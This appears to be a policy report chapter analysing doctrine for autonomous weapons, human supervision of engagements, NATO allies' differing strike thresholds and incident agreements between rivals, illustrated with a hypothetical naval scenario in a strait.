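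A new chapter in the manual on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' use of AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but the manual doesn't provide them.

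The chapter looks ahead and does not authorise anyone to let a machine fire. Elsewhere the manual warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. Even so, the chapter says that an officer's job may change from approving shots to monitoring them, without explaining when the officer should intervene.

The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. The previous edition was 19 months old, so some of that work must have started before it came out. Bloomberg could not establish whether the new manual reflected lessons from the war with Iran, in which US forces were already using AI to help choose targets.

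There is also a gap between the manual and the directive. The directive applies to weapons, while much of the new software recommends targets or assigns weapons to them. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a loophole, because a program ashore that sends six boats against a target has made the decision to attack. But they would also include any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that could cover a program that plans fuel deliveries. Senior officials would then have hundreds of systems to review and little time for the dangerous ones.

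### What Congress would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The committee largely accepted the Pentagon's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but its draft would write the existing review process into law. The weapons would have to allow people to supervise them and intervene, keep records of how they selected targets, and have a fail-safe for manual control. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

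The wording matters when a boat's link is jammed. A boat might satisfy a rule that it "allow for" supervision if its operators can supervise it whenever the link works. But a rule that somebody must supervise every engagement would force the boat to stop operating, or at least to hold fire, as soon as Red started jamming. If Congress wants the stricter rule, it will have to say so explicitly.

The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for judging the risk of escalation, because near misses are much more common than disasters and could be counted. The repository would depend on honest reports from units that might prefer not to file them. The committee assigned the operational testing office to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, at a time when the Pentagon was trying to shrink that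 office.

The committee approved these provisions, but the Senate, the House and the president would all have to accept them before they became law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months. That is a good reason to keep technical specifications out of a statute, but a duty to report near misses would stay relevant much longer.

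### A command with a date

When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he also promised new military career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

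The leaders of Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare the command, set the command's timetable in a memo of 30 November. They planned to send guidance to the joint force and instructions on career fields to the services by 4 December, consult Congress by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the leaders expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

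Vincent lists no milestones for doctrine, although the December guidance might contain some. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, adapt them quickly and win "the cost exchange". The Senate committee's version would make the command explicitly responsible for joint training, interoperability and doctrine. A command with the Pentagon's mission could still write doctrine, but its commander could show success more easily by counting drones.

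The Army's schedule leaves little time for guidance and training. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires (guns, rockets and missiles), combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review. That fiscal year begins on 1 October 2027, also the deadline for the new command. If both keep to schedule, the command will have at most a year to agree on guidance and train units before the Army's target year ends. The Army can start writing its own guidance now, but the Navy and Air Force may then write something different.

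### London, Beijing and Moscow

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In June 2026, defence officials were considering lifting requirements that a human always choose the target, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

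That argument is incomplete, because an adversary's lack of scruples doesn't by itself make a British rule a disadvantage. The rule becomes one when jamming or a mass attack leaves people unable to choose targets in time, and Britain could relax it for those cases while keeping it for others. Changing the rule before buying the weapons would at least give the services time to train, provided officials also wrote down its replacement.

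China and Russia have explained their positions mainly in papers for the CCW talks. China has described unacceptable weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond human expectations. A boat that chooses its own targets but can be recalled could fall outside that description. Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Mother Jones reported that Russia, the United States and Israel were among the arms-producing states that opposed a quick move to binding rules in November 2026.

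These are diplomatic papers, so they don't establish what Chinese or Russian crews learn to do when a link fails. Russian practice provides some evidence. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find and choose targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, but earlier in the same paper they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest. The earlier statement is safer, and it makes the argument for catching up less urgent.

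### Dates side by side

| Capability | In use or due | Written guidance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, with its automatic mode | 1984 | First US directive on autonomy in weapons, November 2012 | Guidance 28 years later |
| Replicator's thousands of drones | Due August 2025 | Revised directive, January 2023 | Guidance about 2½ years earlier |
| AI-aided targeting in the war with Iran | From late February 2026 | New chapter in the targeting manual, April 2026 | Guidance one to two months later, without the ethical guidelines |
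| US Army autonomous fires and combat vehicles | Due by fiscal year 2028 | Rewritten directive, due September 2026 | Unknown, as no new text was public by 4 December |
| Russia's V2U drone | February 2025 | No manual known publicly | Unknown |

The length of each gap depends heavily on which document is counted. The Army gave Patriot units guidance in 1984, including advice not to use automatic mode, so the 28-year gap is only the wait for a department-wide policy. Replicator had a policy in place beforehand, but no public record shows when the units receiving its drones completed their training. Doctrine lag ends only when crews have trained on settled guidance, and armed forces seldom publish that date. Some may also have good internal manuals that outsiders never see.

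The table can't show whether a longer gap makes escalation more likely. No autonomous engagement is known to have widened a war between states, so there are no differing outcomes to compare with the dates. Even if one of these weapons did start a war, the gap might not be the cause, and an investigator would have to find out whether the crew lacked guidance, ignored it or followed wrong guidance.

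### Writing the rules before anyone has used the weapon

Doctrine written before a system is used is partly guesswork. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It gained functions such as drone coordination and live video because frontline units asked for them. A manual written in 2016 would probably have described only a map. Bondar and Mande contrast this with the Pentagon's habit of starting with a grand concept and spending years pushing it down to troops. They argue that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

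Ukraine could learn this way because it was already at war. A mistake with Delta might kill Ukrainian soldiers, but Blue's first serious mistake in the strait might start a war. A force that fields its boats before writing the rules may also learn the wrong lesson from a year without incidents, as the US Army did when its success with Patriot in 1991 made automatic operation seem normal.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Bondar and Mande want the experiments to happen in American training and exercises, where the United States controls the conditions, so that doctrine and tactics develop alongside the technology. Someone worried about escalation could accept that, as long as the boats stay out of the strait until the exercises have produced rules that crews can follow. The main disagreement is over what to do if Red looks ready to attack before those rules exist. Blue would have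 to weigh the risk of failing to deter an attack against the risk of sending out crews who have only half learned their procedures. How long its doctrine has been in draft doesn't settle that choice.

Blue can write some rules before it has used any boats. It can decide which officer may release them, how long a boat without a link waits before returning, and what signal will show Green that the link has failed. New software seldom changes these rules. But Blue needs experience with the boats to decide how large an area one may search alone, because a safe limit depends on how often the software makes mistakes there. Blue can start with a small area, send the boats out with their weapons locked, and enlarge the area only as the software's record improves.

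## Allied policies and exercises: when partners can agree on interoperability

Blue's navy can decide alone how long a boat that loses its link should wait before returning, but the two governments have to agree on what Green's frigate may do in the meantime. Allies have settled such questions about their equipment for decades, for example in NATO's standard for controlling one another's drones.

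### Connecting the machines

The NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines the messages that pass between a control station and a drone, so that one ally's operator can steer the camera on another ally's drone. Allies choose which of five levels of control to share.

| Level | What the other ally's operator can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive the data straight from the drone |
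| 3 | Also control the camera, radar or other payload |
| 4 | Also fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control the whole flight, including launch and recovery |

In a draft of the standard's third edition, NATO included messages for weapons as well as cameras, so Green's operator might have the technical means to release a Blue missile, though not necessarily the permission. The draft warns that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", because the standard doesn't cover the operators' skill or the concept of operations (the plan for who uses the drone and how). From level 3 upwards, it assumes that the allies have such a plan. GlobalSpec, a library of technical standards, includes the same warning in its summary of the standard.

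Allies may also adopt only part of the standard, so two navies that both comply with it may be able to share only camera images. In October 2024, NATO's defence ministers agreed to write standards faster and to get more allies to implement them, according to Agence Europe's *Defence ministers agree new initiative on normalisation*.

NATO's 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan aims for allies to deploy interoperable "systems of systems" together and to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". The plan applies six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Allies could endorse all six and still disagree on whether a person must approve every shot or a boat may choose its own targets within an area. The principles give them shared terms for discussing this disagreement,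 but no way to resolve it.

NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) commits allies to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months in most cases, with no more than about 12 months for testing and integration. The plan acknowledges that new products arrive faster than the alliance can develop doctrine for them. It says doctrine should keep pace but sets no deadline for it.

Exercises have produced good technical results. In April 2023 the members of AUKUS, a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, operated drones and ground vehicles together in Britain. Engineers retrained target-recognition models during flight and exchanged models between the three countries, according to British officials. In September 2026 the UK and the US used a British undersea drone called Excalibur to launch a torpedo developed by the US and Australia. Neither the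 UK nor the US had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026).

NATO described a new round of counter-drone trials on 16 October, in which several countries connected their sensors, command systems and weapons into larger groups. The US, Australia and Japan had tested data sharing in a simulated air defence the month before. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports both.

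Launching a torpedo in a trial proves that three countries' equipment works together. But the organisers normally decide who may fire, and at what, before the trial starts. Deciding this in advance is sensible on a test range, but it removes the disagreement that Green and Blue would face in the strait.

### What the allies still have to settle

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) divides the difficulties into those affecting operations and those affecting decisions. Uneven capability is one of the operational difficulties. In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons, so a handful of allies flew most of the campaign. If only Blue's boats can work under jamming, Blue will do most of the fighting and may resent it.

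Sharing data is also difficult. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as a briefing that leaves out technical details of the source. But software needs large quantities of raw images and signals, which can reveal what a country's sensors cannot see. A rival could also insert false data into the worst-guarded ally's records, and the error would spread to everyone who trains software on them.

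Allies need time to debate decisions, so their decision-making suffers when time is short. In the 1970s NATO's estimate of how much warning it would have before a Soviet attack fell from 30 days to 14, which cut the time for deliberation from a week to four days. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians. It later considered delegating authority in a similar way for ballistic missile defence, where governments would have no time to consult. Lin-Greenberg thinks such delegation could help with machine-speed operations, though a junior commander might then use force in a way that allied governments did not want.

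His article argues from precedent and from what the technology seemed likely to do, so it identifies plausible problems without measuring them. Some have proved easier to solve than others. Britain and Ukraine have since agreed to share battlefield data on a large scale, but there has been little progress on the question of authority.

Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the rules for when they are authorised to kill. If allies with different thresholds share a network, a strike that one of them permits can commit the others to its consequences. The cautious ally learns afterwards that it took part in something its own rules forbid. He thinks an alliance commander can't easily prevent this because the automation is meant to run faster than the commander decides. He accepts that this is not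 yet a crisis.

### How far apart the allies are

Oktenli contrasts Germany with the United States to show that thresholds differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban. US policy permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American officials reject the phrase "meaningful human control", which NATO expert bodies have used. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States, alongside Russia, has also opposed new international rules.

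The practical difference may be smaller than the contrast suggests. A ban on weapons "entirely without human control" would still allow a weapon that a person supervises and can stop. Germany also operates Patriot batteries, which have an automatic mode. The coalition that wrote the agreement collapsed in 2024, so the agreement is weak evidence of what German crews are allowed to do now.

The British standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" is about as flexible as the American phrase, so the two countries could agree on a text without agreeing on what an uncrewed boat may do when it loses its communications link. Britain would also move closer to the US in practice if it dropped its rule that people always choose targets. Semafor reported that other NATO countries were debating similar changes in June.

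The Israeli military analyst David Sharp told The Insider for *США и РФ выступают против ограничений автономного оружия* that countries expecting to fight will not give up an advantage by accepting limits on autonomous weapons. Others, he said, abandon their limits once they face a serious threat. He cites the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which several European states have begun to leave because of Russia. If he is right, allies' thresholds will converge at the permissive end as the danger grows, but one treaty is weak evidence for such a general claim.

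Public opinion also differs among allies. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. In a separate 2018 survey, 13% of respondents in Japan trusted AI, as did 17% in South Korea, 21% in Canada, 25% in the US, 34% in Spain, 40% in Poland and 43% in Turkey.

These surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and popular chatbots, so opinion may have shifted a great deal. The question about trust also wasn't about weapons. Governments don't simply follow the polls either, since a slight majority of Americans opposed weapons that their government permits. Public opinion probably matters most after a mistaken shot, when a minister in Berlin or Seoul has to explain why the country's radar guided it.

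### One radar, one drone and one commander

A single engagement in the strait can test Oktenli's argument. A third ally, Gold, now commands the group. Green's radar finds a Red boat heading for the allied ships, and the network passes the boat's position to an armed Blue drone. Green's rules require a person to approve each strike. Blue's allow the drone to attack any Red vessel inside an area a Blue officer has approved. Gold treats an attack on an approaching boat as self-defence, which needs no specific approval.

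Suppose the Red boat will be able to fire in 90 seconds and the drone needs 40 seconds to reach it. That leaves 50 seconds to decide. Software can apply Blue's or Gold's rule almost at once, while a person needs 30 seconds to review each boat. The table shows what happens if four Red boats come at the same time, all inside Blue's area, and Blue has a drone for each.

| Whose rule applies | Boats attacked in time | If Red jams the link after the drones have their targets | Who answers for a mistake |
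|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's owner (Blue) | 4 | Drones attack inside the area | Blue |
| The commander (Gold) | 4 | Drones attack whatever looks like a threat | Gold's officer |
| The strictest (Green) | 1 with one reviewer, 4 with four | Drones hold fire | The person who approved the strike |

Blue's rule has the advantage that the owner knows its own software. But if Green's radar mistakes a ferry for a Red boat, Blue will answer for an error that began on a Green ship. Gold's rule fits the military habit of holding one commander responsible. However, Gold's officer may know very little about how Blue's drones recognise a threat, and Blue's parliament may not accept another country's rule deciding when a Blue weapon fires. Oktenli points out that responsibility could plausibly fall on the state that owns the weapon, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network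 settings fixed the threshold, and nobody has chosen among them in advance.

Under either of the first two rules, Green's radar could help sink a Red boat without anyone in Green having decided to fight. The strictest rule prevents this by leaving that decision to Green, but it doesn't make Green safe. If a Green officer approves the strike, Red has at least as much reason to treat Green as an enemy.

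Allies also cannot always identify a strictest rule, because these thresholds do not all lie on one scale. Blue's rule permits firing on a Red boat that drifts inside Blue's area and threatens nobody, but Gold's does not. Gold's rule permits firing on a boat outside the area that is about to fire, which Blue's forbids, so neither rule is stricter than the other. A shared system could fire only when every ally's conditions are met, but it would then be more restrictive than any ally is alone. If each of three rules independently blocked one justified shot in five, the system would allow only 51% of justified shots. With ten allies it would allow 11%. Real rules overlap, so the loss would be smaller.

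### When caution disarms everyone

Oktenli recommends that a shared system use the most restrictive threshold any participant has declared. The obvious objection is that one cautious member could then switch off a defence that protects all of them. Red could also get past the drones without defeating them, by sending more boats than the reviewers can handle or by jamming the link and waiting.

The allies could relax the rule by counting only the countries whose equipment or people take part in a particular shot. They could also let Green withdraw its radar data from an engagement instead of blocking it. Blue's drone would then have to find the boat with other sensors, under Blue's or Gold's rule. This complies with Green's law but somewhat weakens everyone's defence, and it works only if the software can discard Green's data after combining them with everyone else's.

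A better reply for the most urgent cases is a separate defensive mode, in which the allies agree beforehand that their ships may fire automatically at incoming missiles. The automated air defences that Summers describes are a precedent, since they fire on their own only within preset limits. An object flying at 250 metres a second just above the waves is not a ferry, a trawler or an airliner, but it could be a friendly aircraft or missile, so the mode would also need reliable identification.

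The four Red boats are harder to fit into such a mode. A boat that approaches at 20 metres a second might be attacking, testing the defence or avoiding a sandbank. Governments under pressure will want to extend the mode to boats, and then to boats further away. The agreement would therefore have to specify the targets, the distance, which officer may turn the mode on, and for how long. Crews would also have to practise changing modes, because the word "ready" misled a Patriot battery in 2003.

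### Afghanistan and the national caveat

Allies have fought under conflicting rules before. In Afghanistan, governments that contributed troops to NATO's force attached caveats that restricted where their soldiers could go and what they could do. Germany kept most of its troops in the relatively quiet north. Other contingents needed permission from home to leave their region or carry out certain operations. Allied commanders complained bitterly about the caveats, especially undeclared ones, which they discovered only when a unit refused an order.

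*NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), by David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, traced the differences in how allies restricted their soldiers largely to domestic politics. Coalition governments tended to impose more restrictions than presidents or single-party governments did, because several parties had to agree on what the soldiers could do. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, allied generals won't be able to remove the differences through discussion, and an election can quickly change a country's threshold for using such weapons.

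The allies had more success connecting their computer networks. At first, the national networks in Afghanistan generally could not communicate with one another, so the allies had no shared picture for tasks such as coordinating artillery. NATO drafted agreements on sharing intelligence and built the Afghan Mission Network for a force from more than three dozen states. According to Lin-Greenberg, it worked so well that NATO based a permanent system on it. That NATO solved this problem but never solved the problem of caveats in the same war is probably the best historical evidence that the two are separate.

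The case is also mildly encouraging, because the force operated for years despite the caveats. Commanders learned which tasks each contingent would accept and assigned them accordingly. At the 2006 Riga summit, allies agreed to help one another in emergencies regardless of their usual restrictions, an arrangement that resembles a separate defensive mode.

When one ally orders a strike and another carries it out, the political consequences can fall mainly on the country that gave the order. Near Kunduz in September 2009, a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The American pilots suggested flying low first to scatter the people around the tankers, but he refused. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. In Germany, a minister resigned and the armed forces' top general lost his post. German prosecutors investigated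 Klein and dropped the case.

Responsibility there fell on the person who gave the order, even though another country owned the aircraft and the bombs. This was possible because everyone knew who he was, and the pilots could question him and later give their account. Blue's drone would not suggest a low pass. A soldier can refuse an order that breaches a national caveat, but a machine on a shared network will reject it only if somebody has written the caveat into its software.

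### Starting with narrow missions

Two UK partnerships from 2026 help show what allies find easy to agree on. On 24 August the UK signed an AI partnership with Ukraine, and on 22 September it announced the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership with the US. Both are too new to have results, and most public information about them comes from the governments involved.

The UK's partnership with Ukraine begins with modest projects. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for detecting intruders at a British defence site, and another explores low-power chips for drones and robots (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*). An earlier agreement between the US and Singapore covered disaster relief. In *The Path of Least Resistance*, Konaev and Chahal (2021) suggest logistics and maintenance as an area for allied cooperation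 on AI.

Narrow missions are easy to agree on mainly because they don't involve shooting. Lin-Greenberg hopes that they will yield lessons for the full range of operations. Allies can learn from them how to exchange data and buy compatible equipment. But Green could work with Blue on spare parts for a decade without learning whether Blue's boats may fire without a link. To learn that, they would need a narrow mission that involves force, such as shooting down missiles close to a ship.

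### Declaring thresholds and rehearsing the conflict

Declared thresholds seem almost indispensable for any shared use of force, because undeclared caveats caused so much trouble in Afghanistan. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form. Blue's drone could then check whether Green has approved before acting on Green's radar track. This works for simple conditions such as an area, a time limit or a required signature, but it works badly for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because no program can check a phrase whose meaning depends on the circumstances. A government would have to decide what its policy means before it could declare a threshold.

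Some governments will prefer not to declare their thresholds, because vagueness lets a coalition cabinet stay together and a declared threshold is useful to a rival. If Red learned that the whole group holds fire without Green's approval, it would know which radio to jam. The allies can keep their declarations secret, but each member that holds a copy gives Red another chance to steal it.

An exercise could reveal many of the remaining problems. The organisers would give three allies conflicting rules, start a fast attack, cut a communications link halfway through and see who fires. Oktenli recommends rehearsing disagreement in this way. Kunertova adds that NATO should clarify its thresholds for escalation and keep the ability to pass information over backup systems that its people have practised using. Such an exercise would embarrass someone, which may be a reason to hold it in private,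 but it would do less harm than finding out in the strait that Gold's officer thought Blue's drones were waiting for him.

### Accepting each other's tests

NATO's plan for rapid adoption encourages allies to recognise one another's certification standards voluntarily. It also creates Innovation Badges for products that have passed activities such as trials at an allied test centre. Sharing results can save years, because two allies that pool their trials can rule out lower mistake rates than either could with its own trials alone.

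Pooling assumes that the allies' boats behave alike, but an article in Eurasia Review disputes this. Two allies may run the same approved model on different computers. In the article's hypothetical example, one computer receives a verification result in time, while the other is busy, misses the deadline and follows its fallback instructions. The computers then make different recommendations, although nobody has hacked either one.

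The article cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After the engineers changed how the computer grouped its calculations, all 1,000 answers matched. The experiment tested only text, and differences in wording don't equate to military errors, but it is good evidence that the same file can produce different behaviour. The proposed remedy is to replay identical missions on each ally's hardware under heat, load and delay, and to check that the safety limits hold.

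Green needs to know how often Blue's boat attacked the wrong thing, in what traffic and under what jamming. A badge that certifies a product's maturity is no substitute for that information. Green could get it from the raw results, including the failures, but Blue may be reluctant to hand those over.

### Sharing data and records

Britain is the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The labs were built around 5 million labelled battlefield images, most of them from the army's Delta system, according to The Jerusalem Post. Very few countries have such data, and Britain offers universities, researchers and companies in return. Each side has something the other lacks, and the war gives Ukraine a reason to move quickly. Allies that are at peace and have similar armies may find it harder to reach such a deal.

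The agreement also avoids the question of authority, because British engineers can train a model on Ukrainian images and British officers will still use it under British rules. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Those uses may raise the stakes, even though the arrangement would stay the same. If a British system picked the wrong target because of a mislabelled Ukrainian image, the two countries would need to know who had checked the labels.

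Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies unwilling to share raw data use secure multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result while keeping each participant's input hidden. Green and Blue could find out that a vessel is probably a Red patrol craft without showing each other their radar images. But hidden inputs make it harder to discover afterwards whose data caused an error.

Shared logs deal with that problem. Oktenli wants the system to record which threshold it applied at the moment it acted. A log can't stop a bad strike, and a jammed drone may never send its log. But the British inquiry into the Tornado depended on American help. Two governments will find it easier to promise such help before an accident, when neither knows which of them will be at fault. Britain and the US made a promise of this kind in 1946, when they agreed to give each other raw signals intelligence "continuously,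 currently, and without request".

### Trusting the strongest ally

The UK-US partnership pairs a British defence taskforce with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to deliver what the Prime Minister's Office calls "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The two countries have shared secrets for 80 years, which makes the technical work much easier, but they agree less on rules. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham used his UN speech that week to promote global rules for AI, which Trump rejects. The US rewrite of its directive on autonomous weapons was overdue and had not been published, so unless American officials had shown it to Britain privately, Britain was starting work on joint systems without knowing which rules its partner would apply to them.

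Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers fear Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable technology that British forces depend on. They still expect Britain to keep relying on the US, and they call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. Britain could learn from testing whether a system works, but not whether an ally will keep supplying it in a crisis.

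An ally that doubts its leader can ask for an opt-out, such as Green's right to withdraw its radar data from a shot. This lets Green join with less trust. But if Green can leave the network at any moment, Blue has to buy its own radar, and Red has good reason to try to frighten Green into leaving.

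## Agreements between rivals on machine incidents

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely enough to collide, and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's ships. Neither navy would stop watching the other, but neither wanted a collision to start a war. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then negotiated an agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion away from political attention.

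### The rules of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It regulated how ships and aircraft behaved but did not limit the fleets themselves. Captains had to avoid colliding, interfering with the other side's formations or manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance. The agreement also banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and required several days' warning of actions that would endanger shipping.

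The agreement did not specify a safe distance in metres, which a computer program would need. The navies later discussed fixed distances but never adopted any, so captains had to use their judgment.

After an incident, the navies exchanged information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Once a year, officers from both sides met privately to review complaints. The meetings had no power to punish anyone, but a captain knew that his own admirals might have to explain his behaviour to the other navy.

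The evidence that the agreement made incidents rarer and milder is weaker than many people believe. The two governments signed it during a general thaw in relations, at the same summit where they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. It also followed several bad years, and calmer ones might have come anyway. Each navy decided for itself what counted as an incident. The agreement didn't cover territorial waters, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed.

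Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, which suggests that other navies also thought such rules worth having. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. This evidence cannot confirm the earlier model's assumption that agreed procedures cut an incident's chance of escalation from 20% to 5%.

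### What would carry over to uncrewed boats

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They offered it for study as one of several confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. A state can't inspect the code in a rival's boats, but it can watch what the boats do, so rules about outward behaviour avoid much of the problem of verifying software.

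Blue could mark its boats with lights, paint or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous they are, but Red couldn't tell whether the marks were true. Blue might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to make Red keep away, or mark an autonomous boat as remotely controlled to avoid alarm. Even honest marks could be wrong because, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, operators have sometimes misunderstood their own machines. A lamp that came on when a boat lost its control link would also show Red that its jamming had worked. A mark showing only whether anyone was aboard would be simpler, and it would be useful if governments retaliate less when no crew dies. However, a navy could mark an empty boat as crewed to protect it.

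Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum distance, but the 1972 agreement suggests adding one. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because radar measures the distance between two boats even when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Two boats approaching head-on at 20 metres a second each close a 500-metre gap in 12.5 seconds. A person who needs 30 seconds to judge the situation needs a gap of at least 1,200 metres. A 2 km minimum would also prevent the accidental fight in the earlier example, which began when boats came within a kilometre of each other.

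A navy could abuse the rule to take territory. If nobody may come within 2 km of a boat, six cheap boats spaced 4 km apart can close 24 km of water. The agreement would have to specify who gives way and protect the right of passage.

Rivals could also give each other advance notice. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing information about autonomous craft that a navy may send to disputed areas, and rivals could extend this to tests. Red could compare the notices with what its ships and satellites observe, but they might not detect a secret test. An attacker can also use notice as cover. In February 2022 Russia presented its build-up in Belarus as an exercise, and days later it invaded Ukraine from there. Even honest notice has a drawback, because the rival learns where to send its listening ships.

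Regular test calls can show that a hotline works, but not that anyone will answer it in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A caller can also lie, and an article in Lawfare points out that this is easier when a technology leaves little evidence and no rules exist. The two navies should therefore agree beforehand what to send, such as a boat's last orders and its log up to the moment the link failed. The caller can't bring back a boat that is out of contact, but can tell Red where it is heading and when its permission to fire expires.

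Closing an area to armed autonomous craft is harder to check, because Red can't see from outside whether a boat is armed and autonomous. A rule that Red could check would have to exclude every uncrewed boat, including unarmed ones that only keep watch. Horowitz and Scharre suggest demilitarised zones and airline routes as candidates. They accept that agreement is hardest in the places where it matters most, since withdrawing boats from disputed water can look like giving up a claim to it. The navy with more crewed ships could also exploit the closure by continuing to patrol with them.

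Blue can also announce, without Red's agreement, that its boats will fire only if someone fires on them first. If Red does the same, neither fleet should start the shooting. Red could watch Blue's boats for months to see whether they follow the rule, but a decoy might still cause a boat to detect an attack that isn't happening.

None of these rules prevents the jamming that cuts the boats off. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which covered harmful interference with each other's command and control networks. That could include jamming an armed boat's link. A similar promise between Blue and Red would keep people in contact with the boats in peacetime. Red might refuse because jamming is its cheapest defence, and if it did promise, it could still jam the boats and blame a technical fault.

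### Promises about military AI

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states promised to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration could make Blue's boats safer, but it contains no rules for encounters between Blue and Red.

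A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign. China had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023 but not the Seoul text. The Spanish text tried to turn earlier principles into practice, so some governments may have objected to its details rather than its aims, but a country still gets little reassurance from a text its rival hasn't signed.

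### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to discuss AI emergencies since 2023. When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November, the two presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

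In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As the Greek outlet InfoCom noted, they did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. The two countries were still setting up the channel on 11 November, when Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents.

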